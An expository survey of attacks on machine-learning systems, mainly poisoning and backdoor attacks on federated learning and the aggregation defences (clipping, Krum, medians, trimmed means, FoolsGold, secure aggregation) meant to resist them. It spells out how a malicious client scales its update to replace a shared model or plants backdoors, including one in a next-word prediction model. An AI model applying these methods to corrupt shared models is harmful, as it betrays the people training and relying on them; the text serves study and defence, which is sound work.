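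The worst case can also be realistic when a company publishes part of its system. Gmail uses a small neural network to identify each attachment's type, which determines the malware detector that examines it. Google has released this network, so anyone can calculate its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made the network misidentify its type in 90% of cases, which could send the file to an unsuitable detector. Google then deployed a more robust version. The study also covers attackers who don't use gradients, on the assumption that they would run much the same search but choose changes at random. Being able to test many changes on a copy of the network therefore matters more to an attacker than calculating gradients.

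This was still a demonstration, and Carlini (2021) had urged researchers to do more of this kind of work. In a talk, he listed ways in which real targets differ from laboratory ones. A malware author, for instance, may have almost no chance to query the detector and may not know its features, but can make large changes. This freedom makes the attacker stronger than in standard image experiments, where researchers have long argued about whether small changes are the right test. Academic threat models can therefore overestimate what attackers know and underestimate how much they can change.

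The hardest argument to settle is that successful attacks may leave no record. If an altered file gets past a detector, the company may never look at it again. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for research into recognising adversarial examples after an attack. But the argument would support almost any claim about hidden attackers, so it can't show that sophisticated attacks are common. The phishing pages suggest they might be rare because a criminal has little reason to try anything better as long as a blurred logo works. If defenders fix the simple weaknesses, that reason disappears, and criminals' past behaviour becomes a poorer guide to what they will do next.

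## How the threat model changed when training was shared

Shared training gives a detector more data, but Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that anyone with a copy of the detector could test intrusions against it. They also noted that many systems already mixed local and shared training, and that nobody yet understood how this affected secrecy. In federated learning, the model can't be kept secret from clients because they need the current version to train it. The server sends it to every client it selects, including any attackers. They can also propose changes to the model itself, which attackers in 2006 could not do.

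### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues designed their training method, federated averaging, for phones with slow or expensive connections. In each round, the server sends out parameters w. Client k trains on its nₖ examples, usually going through them several times, and reaches parameters wₖ. Its update is wₖ − w. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the result to w.

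If the selected clients have n examples in total, the new parameters are

w + Σ (nₖ/n)(wₖ − w).

Suppose a parameter is 2, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples propose changes of +1, −1 and +0.5. Weighted by each client's share of the examples, the changes add up to 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the parameter moves to 2.1. The server has to rely on the example count nₖ that each client reports, because the examples never leave the phones.

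Letting clients take many training steps before sending an update, instead of sending one after every step, reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But the server then sees only the combined result of those steps. Honest updates can also differ a lot, because one person's photos or messages rarely resemble everyone else's. This makes it harder for any defence that looks for unusual updates to tell malicious ones from honest ones.

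### The old terms in the new setting

Attackers' goals are the same as before. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which make the model less accurate overall, from targeted ones, which change its answers on a few inputs and leave its other answers unchanged. These roughly match the older availability and integrity attacks. Specificity is still a matter of degree, since an attacker could, for example, ruin the model for everyone except a small group of clients.

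The contamination fraction becomes a share of the clients instead of the examples. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that this share varies from round to round because the server picks clients at random. If 1% of ten million phones are malicious and the server picks 100, a round includes one malicious phone on average, but about 37% of rounds include none. One bad phone among millions may not matter much, but if ten hospitals train a model together, a single dishonest one is 10% of the clients and probably takes part in every round.

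Attackers also know more in federated learning, because each client needs the features, the algorithm and the parameters to do its job. Of the four parts of knowledge that Biggio and Roli listed, an attacker lacks only other people's training data. Kairouz and colleagues therefore consider black-box attackers less relevant in federated learning than elsewhere.

The biggest change is in the attacker's influence over training. If an attacker types misleading messages into a phone, they poison the data, but the phone's software still computes an update from those messages as usual. An attacker who takes over the software can skip the training and send any update they like. This is called model poisoning, and the 2006 definition of a causative attack doesn't cover it.

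Any data-poisoning attack can be turned into a model-poisoning attack, because the attacker can send the update that the bad data would have produced. It is less clear how much of model poisoning an attacker could imitate with data alone. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) found model poisoning more powerful than training on mislabelled examples. Kairouz and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no proof. They also pointed out that many more clients may be able to poison data than to poison the model. This seems likely, since anyone can feed bad data to their own phone.

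Evasion works as it did before, but it takes less preparation. Papernot and colleagues had to train a substitute network to get useful gradients, while a federated client can calculate them from its own copy of the model. The main defence, adversarial training, is also harder to use. It needs many passes over the data, but a phone may take part in only a few rounds, and generating adversarial examples uses its memory and battery. The defender also cannot look at the data to decide how large a change to train against.

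### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that one client can overwrite the shared model in a single round. If an attacker only trains on backdoored examples and submits the result, updates from honest clients dilute it, and later rounds erase what remains of the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore worked out what the attacker has to submit for the backdoor to survive the averaging.

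Let G be the current model and Lᵢ the model that client i submits. If the server averages m updates equally, the new model is

G + (1/m) Σ (Lᵢ − G).

The attacker wants this to equal X, a model that contains the backdoor. Solving for the attacker's own submission, L, gives

L = m(X − G) + G − Σ (Lᵢ − G), with the sum over the honest clients.

The attacker doesn't know the last term. But when the model is almost fully trained, honest updates pull in different directions and mostly cancel, which leaves

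L ≈ m(X − G) + G.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, equal to 2, and the server averages ten updates. The attacker wants the parameter to be 5, and the other nine updates add up to zero. If the attacker submits 5, the update is 3 and the parameter moves by only 0.3. If the attacker submits 10 × (5 − 2) + 2 = 32, the update is 30, and a tenth of that moves the parameter to 5. If the honest updates add up to 0.5 instead, the parameter ends up at 5.05, so it hardly matters that the attacker doesn't know them.

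Some servers move the model only part of the way towards the average in each round, so the attacker needs a multiplier larger than m. An attacker who doesn't know the right value can increase it gradually and check whether the backdoor works in the next model. In the experiments, the backdoor still worked when the multiplier was somewhat too small, and a multiplier that was too large did not ruin the model.

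Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. In the first, 100 simulated clients, ten per round, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. In the second, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users whose posts trained a model to predict the next word. The server picked 100 of them per round, and the attacker wanted the model to finish particular sentences with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

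One malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round. Accuracy on the backdoor rose immediately to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task stayed the same. Data poisoning under the same conditions did not plant the backdoor at all.

The researchers also gave the attacker a fixed share of the clients and measured the average result over 100 rounds. On the image task, a model-poisoning attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. On the word task, model poisoning needed only eight clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor, even though the server would pick one of the eight only about once in 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more clients to do as well, though the paper puts the number at 400 in the introduction and at 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in the results.

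The near-perfect score on images may overstate the attack's effectiveness. Only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature, and the researchers measured success on altered copies of three photographs. They report that a backdoor fades faster if honest clients have similar images.

These backdoors also differ from those in *BadNets*, where someone had to put a sticker on each sign. Green cars already exist, so the attacker never has to alter the inputs that the finished model classifies, and a defender can't stop the attack by keeping an artificial trigger out of them.

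An obvious defence is for the server to clip updates, which shrinks any that exceed a maximum length without changing their direction. With a maximum length of 1, the attacker's update of 30 in the example shrinks to 1, and the parameter moves by 0.1, to 2.1. Getting it to 5 would take 30 rounds, even if no honest client pushed it back.

A bound on the length of updates has to be loose enough to allow honest ones. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the attacker knew the bound and trained within it. Adding a little random noise to the combined update also helped when the bound was looser.

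### Why no weighted average is safe

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, had already proved a more general result. Suppose the server combines the updates V₁ to Vₙ into

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where none of the weights is zero. If client n is Byzantine and wants the result to be U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Putting this into the first formula cancels everything except U. One Byzantine client can therefore dictate the result whatever the weights are, unless the server gives it a weight of zero, which requires knowing which client to exclude. The proof assumes that the attacker knows all the other updates, but model replacement often works without them. The theorem doesn't cover clipping because clipping isn't linear, so an attacker gains nothing by doubling an update that is already clipped.

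A server could instead pick the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This withstands one attacker but not two. Suppose five honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, one attacker sends 100, and a second attacker sends 17.5. The 100 raises the average of all seven updates to 17.5, which is the value the second attacker sent. The average of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks the second attacker's update.

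Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, ignores updates that are far from the others. To tolerate f Byzantine clients out of n, the server scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and picks the update with the lowest score. In the example, n is 7 and f is 2, so each update is compared with its three nearest neighbours. The server picks 0.8, which scores 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.17, while 17.5 scores about 797. An attacker's update has to be close to several honest ones to be picked, which limits how far it can move the model in one round.

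The proof for Krum requires n > 2f + 2, so up to 48 of 100 clients could be Byzantine. It also assumes that honest updates are drawn independently from the same distribution and contain little random error. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, the typical error in an honest update must be less than about 5% of the length of the true gradient. The gradient shrinks towards zero near the end of training, so the guarantee eventually stops applying, and the proof shows only that the model reaches a region where the gradient is small.

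Krum also wastes most of the honest clients' work, because it uses only one update. MultiKrum instead averages several of the best-scoring updates, and people often prefer it because it works better in practice. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust and tightened the known bounds on Krum's error.

### Medians and trimmed means

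Yin, Chen and colleagues studied two simpler aggregation rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), both of which treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' proposed values. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values, then averages the rest. For the seven updates above, the median is 1.1. Discarding the two highest and two lowest leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, whose average is 1.2. Both results are close to 1.0, the average of the honest updates, while the ordinary average of all seven is 17.5.

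They compared these rules with the best that any method can do. Suppose m clients have n examples each and a share α of the clients is Byzantine. For a well-behaved class of learning problems, no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

(1/√n)(α + 1/√m).

With 100 clients and no attackers, the part in brackets is 0.1. If 10% of the clients are Byzantine, it doubles to 0.2. Adding more clients shrinks only the second term, so it does not reduce the harm from a fixed share of attackers. More data per client does reduce that harm, because honest clients then agree more closely and an attacker's updates can differ less from theirs without standing out.

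The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median does too if each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients, but McMahan and colleagues expected training on phones to involve far more clients than examples per client.

Both rules come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad values cannot distort. ANTIDOTE used medians because they have this property. Yin and colleagues build on the "median of means", an older method that involves splitting the data into groups, averaging each group and taking the median of the averages. In federated learning, each client's data already forms a group. Krum also draws on the median. If more than half of a set of numbers are honest, their median always lies between two honest values, and Blanchard and colleagues' proof extends this idea to updates with many parameters.

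The guarantees weaken as models grow, because an attacker can shift every parameter slightly without standing out on any of them, and the shifts add up, much as tiny changes to thousands of pixels do in an image. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the coordinate-wise rules with the best robust estimators under weaker assumptions about the data. For a model with d parameters, the rules' error can be √d times as large, or 1,000 times as large for a model with a million parameters.

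A more basic problem is that robust aggregation rules assume clients have similar data. If only one client in seven uses a rare word, the other six send updates of zero for that word's parameters. The median is then zero, so the model never learns the word. Even with no attacker, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction model reached 16.2% accuracy when trained with a median, compared with 19.3% for ordinary averaging. Attackers can also design updates to get past robust rules, and NIST (2025) regards clipping and added noise as only partial protection.

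### Hidden data and hidden updates

Many older defences, such as RONI, inspect the training data, which a federated server never sees. The server could test each client's update in a similar way, but it would need clean data that resembles the clients' data. The test would also reject some honest clients, because a model trained on one person's unusual messages may do badly on everyone else's. Like RONI, it would probably miss attacks that barely change general accuracy, including backdoors.

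Often the server cannot see individual updates either, because they can reveal private data. In some word-prediction models, certain parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

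Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to their update and the other subtracts it. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem have updates of 5, 7 and 9 and do all their arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Ann and Bob share the mask 40, Ann and Cem share 13, and Bob and Cem share 62. They send:

- Ann: 5 + 40 + 13 = 58
- Bob: 7 − 40 + 62 = 29
- Cem: 9 − 13 − 62 = −66, which is 34 modulo 100

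The three numbers add up to 121, or 21 modulo 100, which is 5 + 7 + 9. Each number looks random on its own.

If Cem's phone loses its connection before it sends anything, his masks no longer cancel. So the clients split the secrets behind their masks into shares beforehand and distribute them, so that enough of the remaining clients can reconstruct Cem's. But if Cem's number was only late, the server could then unmask it. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask, and the others will help the server remove one kind of mask or the other for a given client, but never both. The protocol works even if a third of the clients drop out. With about 1,000 clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

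*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a full version of the secure aggregation protocol that keeps honest clients' updates private even if an adversary controls a third of the devices and can watch everything on the server. The protocol doesn't ensure that the model is safe. It computes a sum, which a single Byzantine client can control, and the server can't see a client's huge update, clip it or trace it to that client.

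Combining privacy with robustness is difficult because Krum and the median both compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Kairouz and colleagues discuss two partial solutions. Clients can attach a cryptographic proof that their update is within the clipping bound, without revealing the update, but in 2019 such proofs still required a lot of computation and communication. The server can also approximate another kind of median by running secure aggregation several times per round. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) proposes a protocol combining secure aggregation with MultiKrum. Plain masking is still attractive for sensitive data, and *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses it for recordings of patients' brain activity.

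### What else to specify about an attacker

The older threat models leave out several things that matter when clients take part over many rounds. Kairouz and colleagues describe a federated attacker by the method of attack (poisoning data, poisoning updates or evasion) and four other dimensions:

| Dimension | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model inspection | Sees only the model's answers, or an out-of-date copy | Sees the current parameters |
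| Collusion | Each malicious client acts alone | Malicious clients coordinate within a round or across rounds |
| Participation rate | Takes part in a single round | Takes part in every round |
| Adaptability | Fixes the attack in advance | Changes the attack as training continues |

How well an attacker can inspect the current model depends partly on how often they take part in training. A phone receives the current model when the server selects that phone for a round, and the copy becomes outdated as training continues. Someone who controls many phones can nearly always get a recent copy, and an organisation that takes part in every round always has one.

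Collusion weakens defences that examine clients one at a time. In the one-parameter example, three attackers could each send an update of 10, which would look less unusual than one attacker sending 30. With clipping at 1, they could together move the parameter by 0.3 instead of 0.1. One person may be able to do this alone by enrolling many fake clients. Fake clients are especially hard to detect in federated learning because the server can't check whether they hold real data.

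If the server picks 1,000 of ten million phones in each round, a given phone takes part once in 10,000 rounds on average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that common tasks need fewer rounds than that, so many phones would never take part. An attacker with one phone therefore needs an attack that works in a single round, as model replacement does. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues also point out that operators may keep training a model after release, which gives the attacker more chances.

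The ability to adapt helps only attackers who take part more than once. Someone who poisons a stored dataset usually has to supply all the poisoned data before training begins, but a client that takes part in every round can examine each new model, measure how much of its backdoor has survived, and adjust its next update.

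## Experiments on federated learning and how realistic they are

The proofs for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean limit how far a minority of Byzantine clients can move a model, but an attacker who stays within those limits can still ruin the model. Researchers showed this in 2019 in simulations where the attacker controlled about a fifth of the clients. The main dispute since then has been whether anyone could control that many clients in a real system.

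### Hiding among the honest updates

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, noticed that the robust rules all rely on detecting updates far from the rest. Honest updates also differ from each other, so an attacker can hide a small change within that variation. The attacker computes the updates their own clients would have sent honestly and uses them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across all clients. Every malicious client then sends the same values, shifted from the mean by a fixed number of standard deviations.

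Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious and the server takes the median. The attacker needs 26 clients for a majority, so at least two of the 26 honest clients must have values further out than the malicious ones. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about 8% of them lie more than 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is two clients in 26. The malicious clients can therefore shift the median by about 1.4 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues give 1.75, but they count the two clients as a share of all 50 instead of the 26 honest ones.

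Krum fails for a different reason. If a model has d parameters that vary independently with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². An update that lies one standard deviation above the mean in every parameter is also about 2dσ² from each honest update. But the malicious clients all send this same update, so the distance between their updates is zero. Their updates therefore score better than any honest update, and Krum picks one of them.

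A small shift in the parameters does a lot of damage because it is in the same direction every round, while honest clients' errors mostly cancel out. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters by one standard deviation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 20.9%.

They then tested the attack with 51 clients whose data came from the same distribution. With 20% of the clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 66% under Krum, 45% under a trimmed mean and 52% under Bulyan, a rule that applies Krum repeatedly and then takes a trimmed mean. These must be relative falls, since a model that starts at 59.6% cannot lose 66 percentage points. Accuracy fell least under plain averaging, by 28%, because the honest updates diluted the shift to a fifth of its size, whereas the robust rules discard many of those updates.

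The same method can plant a backdoor. With 24% of the clients malicious, the model gave the attacker's label to between 81% and 95% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger under the three robust rules, compared with 7% under averaging. Averaging is still unsafe, because one client can overwrite an averaged model by model replacement. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which aggregation rule is in use could assign one client to model replacement and the rest to their method.

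### Attacks designed for one rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Let w be the model that the server would produce without an attack, w′ the model it produces with one, and s a list of +1s and −1s that records whether each parameter would have risen or fallen. In each round, the attacker chooses the malicious updates that

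maximise s·(w − w′),

which pushes every parameter against the direction of honest training.

The attack on the trimmed mean is simple. Suppose five honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, and two attackers who want a lower result both send 0.5. The server discards the two lowest values, which are the attackers', but it also discards the two highest, which are honest. The remaining values average 0.8, while the five honest values average 1.0. The attackers would get the same result by sending −100, but values close to the honest ones are harder to detect.

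In the attack on Krum, one malicious client sends a model moved a distance λ in the harmful direction, and the other malicious clients send near copies of it. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum picks the malicious model. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each model by its distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. The malicious model has 19 near copies, so it needs to be fairly close to only 59 honest models.

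Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, and gave the attacker 20 of them. The server knew how many clients were malicious, which favours the defender. The table shows the error rates of a neural network trained on MNIST digits:

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Attacker sees only their own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
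|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Under Krum, an attacker who saw only their own clients did almost as much damage as one who saw everything. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, both attackers raised Krum's error rate from 16% to about 90%, which is no better than guessing.

These results don't contradict the proofs. As Fang and colleagues explain, the proofs describe how the error shrinks as clients get more data, but leave out constant factors. An error a hundred times as large can therefore satisfy the same formula.

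They also adapted two defences that filter training data. One, based on the spam-filter defence RONI, discards the updates that most increase the model's error rate on a clean set of examples. The other, based on TRIM, discards those that most increase its loss on the same examples. The TRIM-based defence did better overall. It worked well against the attack on the trimmed mean but not against the one on Krum.

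### Wrong labels and fake clients

An attacker who can't change the software on a device can still mislabel the data. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, simulated 50 clients, five per round, that trained a CIFAR-10 classifier by plain averaging. The malicious clients labelled all their dogs as cats and otherwise trained normally, without knowing anything about the model. The table shows how much the share of dogs that the model recognised fell:

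| Malicious clients | Fall in dogs recognised, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 30% | 50 |
| 40% | 69 |

At 40% the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%. An operator who watches only overall accuracy might miss the attack.

The damage also faded quickly. When the malicious clients stopped after 75 of the 200 rounds, the model recovered almost completely. When they were active late in training, the result depended heavily on whether the server picked one for the last round. If it did, recognition of the attacked class was 12 points lower on average for CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower for Fashion-MNIST. An attacker therefore gains by being available at the right time. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that Google's keyboard app, Gboard, trained only on phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi, so an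 attacker who kept phones plugged in all day would face less competition to be picked.

In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) studied an attacker who enrols fake clients, known as sybils. Ten honest clients each held the MNIST images of a different digit. One fake client with 1s labelled "7" made the model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two fake clients raised this to 96.2%. Two were enough because they had to outweigh only one honest client, the one holding the 1s.

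Their defence, FoolsGold, relies on fake clients sharing a goal. The server adds up each client's past updates and measures the angle between every pair of totals. Clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction lose most of their influence. This is almost the opposite of Krum, which discounts updates that differ from the rest. FoolsGold held up even with 990 fake clients and ten honest ones, but did worst against a single attacker, because a lone fake client has no others to resemble. An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can add random noise to one fake client's update and subtract the same noise from another's, so that the two updates look different but have the same combined effect.

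Fung and colleagues also poisoned a federated intrusion detector. They used KDDCup99, a public collection of about 494,000 records of normal and hostile network traffic, and gave each of 23 honest clients one type of traffic. Five fake clients each labelled a different type of attack as normal. FoolsGold prevented this, but when there was only one attacker, it wrongly penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker. The data was already old, and in a real network every client would see a lot of normal traffic, so the test is weak evidence of how well FoolsGold would protect a modern detector. Label flipping has remained a concern in this field, and *AntiFLipper* (2025), a newer defence against it, cites a 2024 analysis of such attacks on federated intrusion detectors.

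### The argument over clipping

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced model replacement, had also tested clipping and noise. They reported that settings strict enough to stop the backdoor greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task, and that with looser settings the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled 5% of the clients in a round.

Sun and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, 30 per round, and the attacker tried to make it read certain people's 7s as 1s. Unlike earlier researchers, they let honest clients keep correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits. The attacker controlled either 3.3% of the clients, or one in every round, or 0.33%, or one every ten rounds. Even without a defence, the backdoor was much less effective when the attacker had under 1% of the clients. The clipping limit of 3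 then stopped even the stronger attacker, who had to enlarge an update 30-fold to outweigh the other 29 and so could start with a change of only 0.1.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping reduced a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without harming ordinary accuracy, and that a tighter clipping limit with a little noise lowered it to 16%. But three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time after clipping.

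In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues responded to Sun and colleagues with backdoors that affect only rare inputs. In one test, the attacker tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no such aeroplanes, so honest clients have no data that would correct the mistake. In another test, the attacker labelled 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s.

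In the weaker version of the attack, malicious clients add such examples to their data and train normally. In the stronger version, they also keep their model within the clipping limit at every step of training, so clipping never changes their updates. The server picked ten clients per round, and one malicious client took part every ten rounds, so the attacker supplied 1% of the updates. The stronger attack succeeded against clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). The weaker attack succeeded against clipping and the geometric median, but Krum and Multi-Krum stopped it on CIFAR-10. Across five tasks with between 200 and 80,000 clients, the attack needed only 0.5% to 1% of the clients to succeed.

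Wang and colleagues also proved that a network with adversarial examples can be backdoored by changing one layer. If a change of size ε to each of k rare inputs would produce the attacker's labels, then some change to the layer's weights of size at most

ε√k / ρ

produces the same labels without any change to the inputs, and leaves the network's answers on ordinary examples alone. Here ρ is close to zero if any two examples look almost the same to that layer, so the guarantee is most useful for inputs unlike the ordinary ones. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, which is rarely true of a network trained on a large dataset. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

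Both groups' results can be right because they tested different backdoors. Honest clients kept correcting the model in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but couldn't in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments. When honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels, Wang and colleagues' attack was weaker but still fairly effective.

The defences can also harm honest people with unusual data. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest aeroplanes, Krum never picked any of those clients' updates. Adding noise weakened the backdoor but reduced accuracy on Southwest aeroplanes more than on aeroplanes in general.

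### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that nearly all of this research had given attackers far too many clients. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which used federated learning in Gboard. The app had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. The table compares the main simulations:

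| Study | Data | Clients (per round) | Malicious share | What the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 51 (all) | 20–24% | Data on their own clients |
| Fang and colleagues | MNIST and three others | 100 (all) | 20% | Their own clients' models, or everyone's |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST | 50 (5) | 2–50% | Data on their own clients |
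| Fung and colleagues | MNIST and three others | 10 to 50 honest (all) | Up to 99% on MNIST | The current model and fake clients |
| Sun and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | 0.33% or 3.3% | The current model and the clipping limit |
| Wang and colleagues | Images, digits and text | 200 to 80,000 (10 to 100) | 0.5–5% | Rare examples, and in some tests the clipping limit |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Digits and letters, CIFAR-10, shopping records | 1,000 to 34,000 (25 to 50) | 0.01–10% | Data on their own clients, and in some tests the current model |

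They proposed much lower limits on the share of devices an attacker might control in systems with thousands or billions of devices. The limit was 0.1% for an attacker who can only corrupt data, and 0.01% for one who sends false updates, which requires breaking into each device. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent a network of infected ones or compromise a popular app, but would then have to avoid Google's security checks and keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone who could do this could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of the devices, but would probably control the server too.

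At $25 a phone, an attacker would pay $2.5 million to control 0.01% of Gboard's users and $6.25 billion to control 25%, before any other expenses. A government or a large company could afford $2.5 million, but the cost of controlling 25% makes that older assumption look unrealistic.

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which aim to reduce the model's overall accuracy, and designed stronger ones. An attacker who sends false updates trains the model to do worse, then scales the update to do as much damage as the aggregation rule allows. An attacker who corrupts data flips labels and adjusts how many flipped examples each client holds.

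With any of the three robust defences tested (clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean), these attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point at the realistic shares. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of the clients sending false updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy under clipping fell by less than five points. Clipping also takes much less computation because it processes each update once. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so ten times as many clients means a hundred times as many comparisons. Even without an attack, Krum itself reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the clients' data differed, compared with 86.6% for both averaging and clipping.

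They found that limiting how many examples each client can contribute is another simple defence against corrupt data. Training on more examples with flipped labels makes a malicious client's update longer and more harmful, so the limit weakens the attack.

### Objections to the realism argument

The results for clipping are convincing for untargeted attacks, but Shejwalkar and colleagues have weak evidence for their other claim, that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. They measured a model by the highest accuracy it reached in any round, so a model destroyed in round 200 is still scored on its accuracy in round 199. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, the server picks a malicious client about once in 200 rounds, so many models would have had time to become fairly accurate first. The researchers say that a single malicious update stops an averaged model from learning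 any more. If the server picked 5,000 clients per round, which they give as the upper end for real systems, about two rounds in five would include a malicious client. An operator who saved earlier models could go back to one, but would still have to keep the attacker out.

The reported losses under averaging are not always small either. In the paper's introduction, accuracy on handwritten characters falls from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of the clients send false updates, but in its results section the same attack lowers accuracy by only about two points. The introduction also reports a fall from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. Some of these attacks succeeded by the standard that Shejwalkar and colleagues set elsewhere in the paper, where they argue that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company because users might prefer a competitor.

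Their limits on the attacker's share are informed estimates rather than measurements, based on earlier surveys and discussions among specialists at a Google workshop. They also assume the operator can keep out fake clients. If it can't, Fung and colleagues' scenario applies, and the price of a phone no longer limits the attacker.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that simple defences are enough covers only attacks on general accuracy. Its largest gap is backdoors, which have to change only a few of the model's answers. An appendix to their paper acknowledges that flipped labels can plant a backdoor despite modern defences. The backdoor results of Wang and colleagues are still open to the objection that the attack is unrealistic, because it needed 0.5% to 1% of the clients, at least 50 times the proposed limit for false updates.

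Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates impractical when the participants are organisations, such as hospitals or banks, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained computers, and an intruder would have to stay inside one for a long time. In this setting they tested only corrupt data from the organisations' customers, which had no effect even when updates were simply averaged. Their argument is reasonable for most outside attackers, but less reassuring about a dishonest member, who doesn't need to break in and may be one of only ten participants.

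### Attacks and defences since 2021

Researchers still disagree about which attacker to assume. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) repeats the complaint that published attacks rely on too many compromised clients, and adds that random selection of clients and a ban on enlarged updates may greatly reduce an attacker's influence. But *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a defence, which doesn't cover backdoors, for systems where up to half of the clients may be malicious. Testing against such a large share is a sensible way to find where a defence fails, but is little help in judging whether operators need it. *SoK* (2025) provides a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences to make results easier to compare.

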